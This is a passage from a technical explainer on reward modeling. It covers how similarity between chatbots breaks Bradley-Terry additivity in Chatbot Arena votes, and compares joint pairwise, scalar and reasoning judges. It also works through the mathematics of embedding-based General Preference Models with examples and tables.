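*Similar Models, Broken Odds* tests these predictions on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The main dataset has 1.8 million votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at any votes, the researchers labeled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then dropped ties, kept pairs with at least 50 remaining votes, and estimated the scores together with one multiplier for each type of relation, fixing the multiplier for unrelated pairs at 1.

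| Relation | Pairs, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2023–24 (95% interval) | Multiplier, 2025 | Error correlation implied by 2023–24 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 | 0.37 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 | 0.20 |

The correlations in the last column assume that errors for unrelated models are uncorrelated. If those errors have a correlation of 0.3, the figures rise to 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

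Multiplying the log-odds by 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, results against other models imply that Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. Its observed lead in log-odds is about 1.45 times the implied one.

The researchers also checked the result without fitting any scores. For each pair, they compared the direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. Additivity requires a ratio of 1, and unrelated pairs came very close, with an average of 0.99. The ratio was 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for models from the same lab.

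Launch timing does not seem to be the cause. Chatbot Arena shows new models often, and frequently against their predecessors, but dropping each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. How ties are counted matters more. Users called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models. Counting ties as half a win for each side lowered the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. So people often can't tell near-copies apart, but when they pick one, they agree on the winner more than the scores predict.

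The 2025 data cover 53 newer models and 135,634 votes. All three multipliers are above 1 and jointly differ from the Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.004), but each is uncertain on its own. A smaller dataset, MultiPref, paired its models at random, which rules out Chatbot Arena's choice of pairs as the cause of the effect. Its multipliers are 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for the same lab, but both intervals include 1.

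Another dataset, PRISM, in which people rated up to four answers to the same prompt, gives more direct evidence of correlated errors. After each model's average rating is subtracted, the ratings of two versions of the same model have a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. By the formula above, these correlations imply a multiplier of 1.31, close to the one from Chatbot Arena, although PRISM contains only two pairs of versions.

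These results are evidence against limited attention as the main reason why votes between near-copies break additivity. The simplest attention account, in which similar answers are harder to tell apart, predicts attention multipliers below 1. The results don't refute Xing's model, which lets the multiplier take any value. Perhaps a reader who can ignore everything two answers share has more attention left for their differences.

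### Which similarities matter

Family labels are only a rough guide to how similar two answers are, so *Similar Models, Broken Odds* also measures the overlap in wording between each pair of models' answers, giving more weight to rare words. In the 2025 data, each standard deviation increase in wording similarity raised decisiveness by 12%. Once the statistical model included wording similarity, the family labels added almost nothing.

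The result was weaker in a 2024 sample of votes that included the answer texts. In that sample, formatting predicted decisiveness slightly better than wording did, and the family labels still improved the predictions. In both years, similarity in meaning predicted decisiveness less well than similarity in wording. This fits the idea that people compare near-copies on the few visible details that differ, but the data are observational. Models with similar wording may also receive similar prompts, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the prompts from that of the wording.

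### Predicting new votes

The researchers tested whether the multipliers improve predictions on held-out votes. They held out, in turn, a random fifth of the votes, all the votes for a fifth of the pairs, and later votes. Plain Bradley-Terry scores with an allowance for ties had an average loss of about 1.05 nats per vote. Adding six parameters for the decisiveness and tie rate of each type of relation reduced the loss on the 2023–24 data by 0.6 to 1.1 thousandths of a nat per vote. On votes between related models, the reduction was 6.6 to 11.2 thousandths. Nearly all of the improvement came from predicting ties.

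More flexible models had to learn from the votes alone which pairs were special, and they did worse. One of them, an embedding model like the general preference model of Zhang and colleagues, gave each chatbot four extra parameters. These models gained at most 0.0002 nats per vote and predicted unseen pairs less accurately than plain scores did.

Such small numbers are partly a property of the measure. For a pair with score gap g, using the right multiplier instead of 1 reduces the expected loss by about

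$$\frac{(k-1)^2 g^2}{8}$$

With a typical gap of 0.5, correcting a 10% error in the log-odds lowers the loss by only 0.0003 nats but changes the predicted win rate by about one percentage point. Modeling a real departure from additivity may therefore improve the loss very little. On held-out votes between related models, plain scores gave log-odds about 9% too close to zero, and adding only the decisiveness multipliers reduced this error to about 4%.

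The multipliers may not carry over to new models. In a stricter test, the researchers estimated them on the 2023–24 votes and applied them unchanged to related pairs in the 2025 data. The gain in predicting winners was 0.14 thousandths of a nat, with an interval from −2.92 to 1.68, which is inconclusive. The multipliers also made the predictions somewhat too extreme. The single multiplier that best fitted the related pairs in 2025 was 1.11, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.28.

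The safest way for a lab to decide whether a new version beats the old one is to compare the two directly. In simulations based on the fitted multipliers, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Votes from comparisons with other models left a bias of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes were used.

### Why the ranking survives

The correction hardly changes the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. No model moved by more than three places, and no two versions or sizes of the same model swapped order. One reason is that most votes are between unrelated models. The other is that a positive multiplier can change the size of a score gap but not its sign, so people still usually prefer the answer with the higher score.

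He and Natenzon prove the converse. If a table satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, some set of scores and positive multipliers reproduces it exactly. So when each pair can have any positive multiplier, the model rules out only cycles among the majorities.

Similarity imposes a further restriction. Write each multiplier as k = 1/d, where d measures how different two answers are. Suppose d behaves like a distance, so that the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. For scores in the order A, B, C, this gives

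$$\frac{s(A)-s(C)}{d(A,C)} \;\ge\; \frac{\big(s(A)-s(B)\big)+\big(s(B)-s(C)\big)}{d(A,B)+d(B,C)}$$

The right side lies between the ratio for A and B and the ratio for B and C, just as the average speed of a two-part journey lies between the speeds of its parts. The preference for A over C is therefore at least as strong as the weaker of the preferences for A over B and B over C. This property is called moderate stochastic transitivity. He and Natenzon prove that a model has a distance of this kind exactly when it satisfies a slightly stricter form of that condition.

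Elimination by aspects and Thurstone's correlated errors both use a true distance, so neither can produce the earlier table in which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and only 60% prefer A to C. The rectangle figures of 85%, 50% and 67% are compatible with a true distance because they violate only strong transitivity.

Even when a ranking survives, Bradley-Terry training may not recover it, as Xing's reversal example showed. Xing's default term is more disruptive than a multiplier because, if large enough, it can outweigh the reward gap and change which answer people prefer.

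### How shifting weights create cycles

A multiplier scales the whole score gap. If the importance of each attribute changes from pair to pair, the gap itself changes, and the order of the two answers may change too.

Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment with three gambles of roughly equal average value. Gamble A offered a 29% chance of $3, B a 5% chance of $17.50 and C a 9% chance of $9.70. People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time, but A to C only 51% of the time. Because the last figure is the lowest, a multiplier based on distance cannot reproduce these numbers. Mellers and Biagini's explanation is that B and C have similar chances of winning, which draws attention to the difference in their prizes.

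Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, take the idea further. Their model has one weight for each feature, but people compare two items only on the features where the items differ most. If S(A, B) is the set of those features, the log-odds are

$$\ell(A,B) = \sum_{f \in S(A,B)} w_f\,\big(A_f - B_f\big)$$

The true ranking uses every feature. Suppose three answers have the following marks out of ten, and every feature has a weight of 0.25.

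| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5 | 18 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

With all the features, C is best, then A, then B. Now let people use only the feature with the largest difference.

| Comparison | Largest difference | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Accuracy, 9 against 5 | 1.00 | 73% | 56% |
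| B over C | Clarity, 8 against 4 | 1.00 | 73% | 38% |
| C over A | Brevity, 8 against 3 | 1.25 | 78% | 56% |

The three majorities form a cycle, so no scalar reward can match them all. The cycle remains if people use the two features with the largest differences, and disappears only when they use all three features. Each person's marks and weights are fixed, and the cycle arises because each comparison leaves out at least one feature.

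Bower and Balzano trained their model on 5,150 comparisons of how compact the shapes of US legislative districts are. On six of seven test sets, its ranking agreed with people's full rankings better than the ranking from a simpler Bradley-Terry model using the same features. On judgments about photographs of shoes, it did no better than the Bradley-Terry model.

Shifting features can produce cycles, but in the district data they disturbed the order without producing any. Among 48 triplets that the researchers could check, 17 violated strong transitivity, 3 violated moderate transitivity and none violated weak transitivity, as a cycle would. In 4 of 20 pairs, however, the district that usually won the direct comparison usually placed lower in full rankings. A joint model that predicted those direct comparisons perfectly would disagree with the rankings people gave when they considered more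 districts at once.

### From whole models to single answers

The Chatbot Arena results concern scores for entire language models, averaged over many prompts, whereas a scalar reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Averaging can make comparisons between unrelated models look less decisive even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly for every prompt.

Suppose one chatbot leads its older version by 1 on the log-odds scale on every prompt, so it wins 73% of the time. Against an unrelated chatbot, it leads by 3 on half the prompts and trails by 1 on the other half. Its average lead is again 1, but its win rates on the two halves are 95% and 27%, which average to 61%. Averaged across prompts, the comparison with the older version looks more decisive. A scalar reward model that scores the answers to each prompt separately could still predict every comparison correctly.

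*Similar Models, Broken Odds* looks for signs of this. Letting each chatbot's score vary across 20 topics did not remove the multipliers, but prompts still vary a lot within such broad topics. An experiment with four language models as judges controlled the prompts more closely. Each judge chose among three answers, the third being either a near-copy of the first or an unrelated answer of similar quality. Pooled over prompts, the near-copy took votes mainly from the first answer, which raised the log-odds of the second over the first by 0.10. Within individual prompts the increase was only 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09, and it was clear for two of the four judges. Part of the pooled effect may therefore come from related chatbots doing well on the same prompts.

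Reward models have to compare near-copies, because RLHF often compares several answers from the same language model to the same prompt. The most relevant human data are 177,467 comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Pairs from the same language model had a multiplier of 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24) relative to pairs of one human-written and one model-written summary.

This estimate is fragile. When the researchers fitted the dataset's training and validation parts separately, the multipliers were 1.02 and 1.08, and both intervals included 1. Among summaries written by models, comparisons became less decisive as the texts became more similar in meaning, the reverse of the Chatbot Arena pattern. A more precise simulation also raised the multiplier for summaries from different model families to 1.15, which left almost no difference between related and unrelated models. The researchers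 call the test inconclusive, so it is still unknown whether scalar reward models understate people's preferences between near-copies.

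## Does reading both answers together help a model see small differences?

Nearly identical answers pose another problem for scalar reward models, which would remain even if human preferences were perfectly additive. As long as preferences contain no cycles, scalar rewards can rank every pair correctly. For math problems with a known answer, it is enough to give every correct solution a reward of 1 and every incorrect one a reward of 0. If a joint pairwise model still does better on pairs of nearly identical answers, the reason must be that a comparison is easier to compute, or to learn from data, than two separate scores.

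### Why a comparison may be easier

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40, travels 150 km at 60 km/h, waits 15 minutes, then travels 40 km at 80 km/h. Two solutions for the arrival time differ in one conversion and the times calculated from it.

| Step | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| First leg | 150/60 = 2.5 hours = 2 h 30 min | 150/60 = 2.5 hours = 2 h 50 min |
| Reaches the stop | 12:10 | 12:30 |
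| Leaves the stop | 12:25 | 12:45 |
| Second leg | 40/80 = 0.5 hours = 30 min | 40/80 = 0.5 hours = 30 min |
| Arrives | 12:55 | 1:15 |

A scalar model that reads solution B has to detect that 2.5 hours is not 2 h 50 min, and nothing in the input points to that line. It has to check the divisions, the wait and the additions just as carefully, because another solution could have its mistake in any of them. It then has to carry the result of this checking to the last token, where a single number must also reflect clarity, tone and everything else people care about.

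A joint model can use its attention layers to match each line of B with its counterpart in A. The solutions first differ at "30 min" and "50 min", so the model only has to decide which of those is right. To do that, it still needs to know that half an hour is 30 minutes. Joint reading should therefore help most with mistakes that are hard to find but easy to recognize once found.

The size of the errors in the scores matters too. The earlier formula for human judges with correlated errors also applies to a scalar model's scores. If the correct rewards differ by 0.2 and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the model ranks the pair correctly only 68% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, it is right 93% of the time. The correlation is probably high for near-copies, because a network that reads from left to right processes a shared opening identically in both.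 Scalar models therefore probably rank near-copies more accurately than they would if the errors were independent. Errors specific to the passage that differs, such as missing the faulty conversion, can still lead to a wrong ranking.

Machine translation research gives some support to the idea that a second text helps. COMET is a metric that reads a sentence and its translation and predicts a quality score. *COMET-poly* (2025) adds another translation of the same sentence to the input, choosing the one most similar to the translation being scored. The output is still one score for one translation, but the score is considerably more accurate. Adding a human score for the extra translation improves accuracy much further, presumably because the model then only has to estimate the difference from a known score.

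### Matched comparisons of trained models

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compared joint and scalar models by training T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model, in both formats on the same 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. The joint model read two summaries together and output a letter to indicate which was better. Its choices matched human preferences on 73.2% of validation pairs, compared with 71.3% for the scalar model.

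However, the two models also learned from different labels. The scalar model read one summary and output "Good" or "Bad", and its score was the probability of "Good". For training, Zhao and colleagues labeled the winner of each pair good and the loser bad, so a decent summary that lost to an excellent one counted as bad, but could count as good in another pair. The usual Bradley-Terry loss avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between two scores. Some of the 1.9-point gap may come from this difference in labels.

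In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a scalar reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, and also trained a joint pairwise model. They trained both from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with one pass through the same mixture of public datasets. They then tested both on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| RewardBench category | Scalar model | Joint model | Difference |
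|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 98.3% | −1.1 |
| Hard chat | 65.1% | 65.8% | +0.7 |
| Safety | 87.8% | 89.7% | +1.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 94.7% | +8.3 |

The joint model made less than half as many errors as the scalar model on reasoning problems, where matching solutions step by step should help. But the models also differed in output format. The scalar model had to learn a new final layer, while the joint model kept the language model's output layer and used it to choose between the letters A and B. That layer had already learned to answer questions about a text, which could help on reasoning problems in particular.

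Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, compared two models for judging how realistic the vehicles in generated driving videos look. Both used a frozen image network to convert each picture of a vehicle into a vector. The scalar model then scored each vector separately with a small network, while the joint model used a small network that took in both vectors and compared them. The joint model was right on 95% of test pairs and the scalar model on 91%.

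The design of the scalar version may explain part of this gap. It squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1 before subtracting, so two scores can differ by at most 1 and the predicted probability can never exceed σ(1), about 73%, even for an obvious pair. Training keeps pushing the scores of good pictures toward 1 and bad ones toward 0, which leaves little room to separate those in between. The labels were also synthetic, since the researchers created the worse pictures by giving the video generator less information. The image network processed each picture alone, so the gain, if real, came from comparing two vectors and did not require matching details across the raw pictures.

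*You Only Judge Once* comes closest to isolating the effect of joint reading. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained two 4-billion-parameter models to judge answers to questions about images and videos. They trained two versions of each model on the same 73,000 samples, and both versions output one number per answer. The only difference in input was that the joint version read all the candidate answers in one sequence. The joint version's loss is identical to the Bradley-Terry loss for two candidates, and for more than two it rewards giving the best answer the highest score.

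| Base model | Prompted, no training | Trained on single answers | Trained on answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 59.7% | 54.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.5% | 63.0% | 65.1% |

These are averages over six tests. The gap of almost 11 points for Molmo2 is probably misleading, because the scalar version did worse than the same model with no training, which suggests that its training went badly. The 2.1-point gap for Qwen is more credible, but Qwen's scalar version was ahead by 2 to 4 points on three tests, all of which involve comparing two answers about an image. The joint version was ahead by 7 to 9 points on the other three, two of which involve picking the best of four answers.

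The joint model reads from left to right, so its score for the first answer cannot depend on the second. The second score can still reflect the full comparison, because the model has read both answers by then. For example, if the first answer gets 1.2 and the comparison favors the second by 0.3, the model can give the second answer 1.5, regardless of what it would have scored alone.

The argument for joint reading predicts that its advantage grows as the two answers become more alike, which an average over a benchmark also can't show. A direct test would sort the pairs by how much text the two answers share. It would also give the scalar model an unrelated passage of the same length as the missing answer, so that the two formats differed only in whether the extra text was relevant.

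### Reasoning judges and the treatment of ties

A judge that writes an analysis of a single answer before grading that answer is still a scalar model. Comparisons between such judges and joint models depend heavily on how researchers count ties.

Joint reading produces the largest gains in models with no special training as judges. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected answers in 47 language varieties, and people graded each answer from 1 to 5 on how close it came to the quality expected of a native speaker. Eight language models then graded the answers, either one at a time or two side by side. The researchers inferred each model's preferences from its grades.

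| Model | Preference accuracy, one at a time | Preference accuracy, side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 57.1% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 59.2% |

Grading the two answers side by side instead of separately raised accuracy by 10.5 to 18 points across all eight models. Accuracy below 50% can still be better than guessing here, because the outcome can be a win, a loss or a tie. A model that grades answers separately on a five-point scale will often give both a 4, which counts as an error if people preferred one of them. When it grades them side by side, it can give one a 4 and the other a 5 to show a slight preference. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from fewer ties.

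Ties can't explain all of the improvement, because the individual grades also matched the human grades better, with macro-F1 rising by 6 to 12 points. Seeing the second answer seems to help the model use the scale, and it helped more than three graded examples did. But the human graders had also read both answers together, so their grades may depend on the competing answer, which a model that reads only one answer can't take into account. An untrained judge's uncertainty about the scale is also a weak guide to reward models, which learn their own scale from thousands of comparisons.

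In the best comparison of reasoning judges, training removes most of the advantage of reading both answers together. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models of two sizes as joint and scalar judges on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs. The joint judge analyzed both answers and named the better one, while the scalar judge analyzed one answer and scored it from 0 to 10. Training reinforced the scalar judge's analyses when its separate scores for the two answers ranked them correctly, so both judges learned from the same preference labels.

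A comparison of joint and scalar judges is fair only if it treats ties the same way for both. A joint judge's verdict is in effect a tie when it changes with the order of the answers. Averaging accuracy over both orders counts that pair as half right, while requiring the correct verdict in both orders counts it as wrong. For a scalar judge, a tie is a pair of equal scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives half credit for these ties.

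The table shows the J1 judges' results under both rules. PPE Correctness contains 12,700 pairs from tests with checkable answers, such as math and coding problems, and JudgeBench contains 350 difficult pairs. The last column adds half of the scalar judge's ties to its accuracy.

| Test and model size | Joint, undecided pairs wrong | Scalar, undecided pairs wrong | Joint, undecided pairs half right | Scalar, undecided pairs half right |
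|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8B | 43.9% | 53.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| PPE Correctness, 70B | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench, 8B | 45.4% | 57.7% | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| JudgeBench, 70B | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

Under the strict rule, the scalar judge is far ahead at 8B, mainly because the joint judge reversed its verdict on 29% of the PPE pairs, while the scalar judge tied on only 9%. With half credit, the two formats are within a point of each other on PPE at both sizes. On JudgeBench, the differences go in opposite directions, and with only 350 pairs, each accuracy is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

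The strict rule also understates how well either judge could do in practice, because a developer can run the joint judge several times in each order and take the majority verdict, or average several scores from the scalar judge. *J1* reports that repeated sampling leaves fewer pairs undecided in both formats.

The near-equality may arise partly because a reasoning judge can write its own answer for comparison. J1 judges often produce a reference answer and check the given answer against it. In the train problem, a judge could work out 12:55 and then reject solution B without reading solution A. This works only when the judge can solve the problem, and it is less useful for questions of style, which have no single reference answer.

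The training data may also have been poorly suited to revealing any advantage of the joint format. In 17,000 of the 22,000 pairs, the worse answer came from a model responding to an altered version of the instruction, so the two answers probably differed in obvious ways. The result is good evidence that joint reading isn't needed for judging correctness in general, but weaker evidence that it isn't needed for comparing nearly identical answers.

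### Learning from pairs while reading single answers

Some of the gains credited to joint reading could come from training on comparisons, and scalar models can also be trained this way. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this training on a 9-billion-parameter judge of generated images. They trained it first on graded examples and then on about 4,000 preference pairs. The judge scored each image separately throughout, and only the formula that produced the training signal combined the two scores in a pair.

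With ties excluded, the second stage raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.2% on one test of image generation and from 65.8% to 67.9% on another. On a test of image editing, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 58.2%. These gains are at least about as large as the joint model's advantage in *SLiC-HF*, and they required no joint reading. The extra round of training may account for some of them.

Training on comparisons doesn't always help, however. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reviews cases in which it improved mathematical reasoning and the ranking of speech recordings, but also experiments on Atari games in which neither pointwise nor pairwise training was consistently better. So if a study changes both the loss function and the input, we can't tell which change caused a gain, or whether one hid a drop in performance caused by the other.

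Developers can also train one model to judge answers both singly and in pairs, then deploy it in only one of these formats. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) adds pairwise examples to the training of a judge that will later read single answers. Its analysis requires that these examples not move the judge away from the settings that are best for scoring answers alone. When that condition holds, a scalar model can gain some of the benefit of comparison during training without having to read pairs once deployed.

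### Irrelevant differences

Comparing two texts makes every difference easier to find, including those that should not affect the judgment. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on four open language models acting as judges. Each judge first chose between two chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts the same, including any mistakes. The table shows how often the judges switched to the rewritten answer.

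| Style added to the losing answer | Switched, scoring one at a time | Switched, comparing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The researchers ran each direct comparison in both orders and combined the results, so order effects don't explain the difference. But a low switching rate could also mean that a judge responds weakly to everything, including real improvements.

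A second experiment addresses that concern. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check, and told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed them. The judges could usually tell an answer that followed all three from one that did not, whether they compared the two directly or scored each separately. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of separate scores hardly changed.

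When both answers followed every instruction and differed only in style, the judges' separate scores were tied for 85% to 93% of pairs. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

Tversky's elimination by aspects shows how a direct comparison can magnify a trivial difference. Suppose two answers share features worth 6 points, and one also has an assertive tone worth 0.2. A judge that scores them separately in whole numbers gives both a 6. In a direct comparison, the shared features cancel and only the tone is left, so Tversky's model predicts that the assertive answer wins with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0), or 100%. The same cancellation also exposes a faulty conversion in a long solution.

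But cancellation can't be the whole explanation. When one answer breaks an instruction, that difference remains after the shared features cancel, and it should outweigh tone. The drop in accuracy on these pairs suggests that the judges gave style too much weight, rather than using it only to break ties.

Whether sensitivity to style is a fault depends on what the model is for. These judges had instructions to assess formatting, so preferring an assertive answer that broke the rules was a mistake. But a preference model has to predict what people choose, and Tripathi and colleagues cite evidence that people are also drawn to assertive answers. A joint model that responds to tone might predict those choices more accurately but judge quality less well. The judges also had no training in comparing answers, so a joint model trained on labels that ignore style might be less easily swayed by it.

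*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness for wordy or authoritative-sounding answers. Its remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyze each answer separately before comparing the two. PRePair did better than direct comparison on LLMBar, a test designed to mislead judges, and better than separate scoring on MT-Bench, which has more ordinary questions. So a judge may be able to keep the benefit of reading both answers if it assesses each one before looking for differences.

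## Which cycles can a model represent, and does it have to read both answers together?

A joint pairwise model with enough capacity can match any table of preferences, including one with cycles. But a model can also represent cycles while reading each answer separately, as long as it describes each answer with more than one number and compares the descriptions in the right way.

A model can also read answers together and still not represent a cycle among them. The judge that Yang and colleagues trained reads several answers in one sequence but gives each a single score, so its verdicts from one reading always form a ranking.

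| | Verdicts always form a ranking | Verdicts can form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each answer alone | Scalar reward model | Embedding preference model |
| Reads the answers together | Judge that scores all candidates in one reading | Joint pairwise model |

A richer description of each answer doesn't let a model represent a cycle unless the comparison formula also changes. Scalar reward models already compute a long vector for each answer before the last layer reduces it to one number. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers in a cycle, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3. They describe each answer with two yes-or-no features. A reward based on the first feature alone must treat two of the answers as equal. A reward based on both features can tell all three apart but still can't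 represent the cycle. In both cases the best available prediction is 50% for every pair, so the second feature doesn't improve the fit.

### How the General Preference Model works

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues is an embedding preference model. Like a scalar reward model, it is a language model with a small layer on top, and it reads the prompt and one answer at a time. The layer outputs an even number of values, grouped into pairs of coordinates. With one pair, the model represents each answer as an arrow from the origin to a point (x, y) in a plane.

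To compare A with B, the model rotates A's arrow a quarter turn counterclockwise, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x). It then multiplies the result by B's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products:

$$s(A,B) = \langle R\,v_A,\, v_B\rangle = x_A\,y_B - y_A\,x_B, \qquad R = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The score s is the log-odds of A over B, so σ(s) is the probability that people prefer A. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of s, so the predicted preference can't depend on their order, as it often does in joint models.

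The same score equals the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B, measured counterclockwise. A therefore beats B whenever B lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from A. Cycles are possible because moving counterclockwise eventually leads back to the starting point, unlike moving in one direction along a number line.

Take three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart.

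| Answer | Angle | Vector | Score against the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.50) = 0.87 |
| B | 120° | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−0.50) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.50) = 0.87 |
| C | 240° | (−0.50, −0.87) | (−0.50) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 |

The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87 and σ(0.87) is 0.70, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 70%. Shortening every arrow by about 11% lowers the three probabilities to 2/3.

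With more coordinates, the model computes this score in each plane separately and adds the results:

$$s(A,B) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l\,\big(x_{A,l}\,y_{B,l} - y_{A,l}\,x_{B,l}\big)$$

The weights λ depend only on the prompt, so one plane can count more for a coding question than for a poem request. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different planes may capture helpfulness, correctness or style. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, used three planes and reported that these roughly specialized in trade-offs such as helpfulness against verbosity. They write the formula with the opposite sign, which only reverses the direction of wins around the circle.

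The General Preference Model reads each answer only once, so it needs less compute than joint models, which read answers in pairs. But because it reads answers separately, it can't match two solutions line by line. In the train problem, the vector for solution B must already reflect the faulty conversion before the model compares the solutions.

### Can vectors store any table of preferences?

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any finite table of log-odds, some set of vectors reproduces every entry exactly. Their proof gives each answer two lists. One is a name tag, with a 1 in the answer's own position and 0 elsewhere. The other contains half of the answer's log-odds against each answer in the table. For the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, where each log-odds is 0.69, the lists are:

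| Answer | Name tag | Half the log-odds against A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.35, −0.35 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | −0.35, 0, 0.35 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0.35, −0.35, 0 |

To score A over B, the model uses B's name tag to select A's entry for B, and A's name tag to select B's entry for A. The score is the first entry minus the second. The entries round to 0.35 and −0.35, and the difference between the unrounded values is 0.69.

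This method uses 2n numbers for each of n answers, but n are enough, or n−1 if n is odd. Three answers therefore need only two numbers each, so points in a plane can represent any table for them. For example, the points A = (1, 0), B = (−0.4, 1) and C = (−0.5, −1.25) exactly reproduce the earlier cycle based on accuracy, clarity and brevity, with log-odds of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.25.

The theorem's proof stores preferences in a lookup table of vectors. It doesn't show that a network could work out suitable vectors for answers it has never compared. Developers also have to choose the number of dimensions in advance, and Zhang and colleagues tried two to eight. The next table extends the earlier count of free numbers to vectors of these sizes, leaving out changes that don't affect any score, such as rotating all the vectors together.

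| Answers | Scalar rewards | 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | Full table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 17 | 30 | 44 | 45 |
| 16 | 15 | 29 | 54 | 92 | 120 |

Eight dimensions come close to full freedom for ten answers but fall well short for sixteen. A joint model has no such built-in limit.

### Bradley-Terry as a special case

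If every answer's vector is (r, c), where r is its reward and c is the same positive constant for all answers, the score becomes

$$s(A,B) = r_A\,c - c\,r_B = c\,(r_A - r_B)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a choice of units. All the arrow tips lie on one horizontal line, so no path goes around the circle.

If the second coordinate can vary but must stay positive, we get the model of strength and consistency that Bertrand and colleagues used for games. An answer with strength u and consistency v has the vector (uv, v). One plane is therefore enough for Xing's reversal example, where the vectors (0.4, 0.2), (2, 2) and (0, 1) reproduce all three log-odds.

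These vectors have different lengths, however, and Zhang and colleagues rescale every vector to length 1 to keep training stable. In one plane, this rules out an exact Bradley-Terry model with three or more different rewards. If the angle from A to B is p and the angle from B to C is q, additivity requires

$$\sin p + \sin q = \sin(p+q)$$

which fails unless two of the three vectors coincide.

The size of the error depends on the scale. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C. Additivity then requires 80% to prefer A to C, but unit vectors that match the first two figures give 73%. Zhang and colleagues also divide every score by 0.1 in training, which multiplies it by ten. Neighbouring vectors then need to be only 4 degrees apart, where the sine curve is almost straight, and the figure for A over C is 79.95%.

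A second plane removes even this error. The construction shrinks all the original vectors by the same factor until none is longer than 1, then gives each answer a second pair of coordinates (p, 0), with p chosen to bring its total length to exactly 1. The second plane adds p × 0 − 0 × p′ = 0 to every comparison, where p′ is the other answer's value of p. A larger λ makes up for the shrinking. A normalized model therefore needs at most two more dimensions to represent the same preferences as an unnormalized one.

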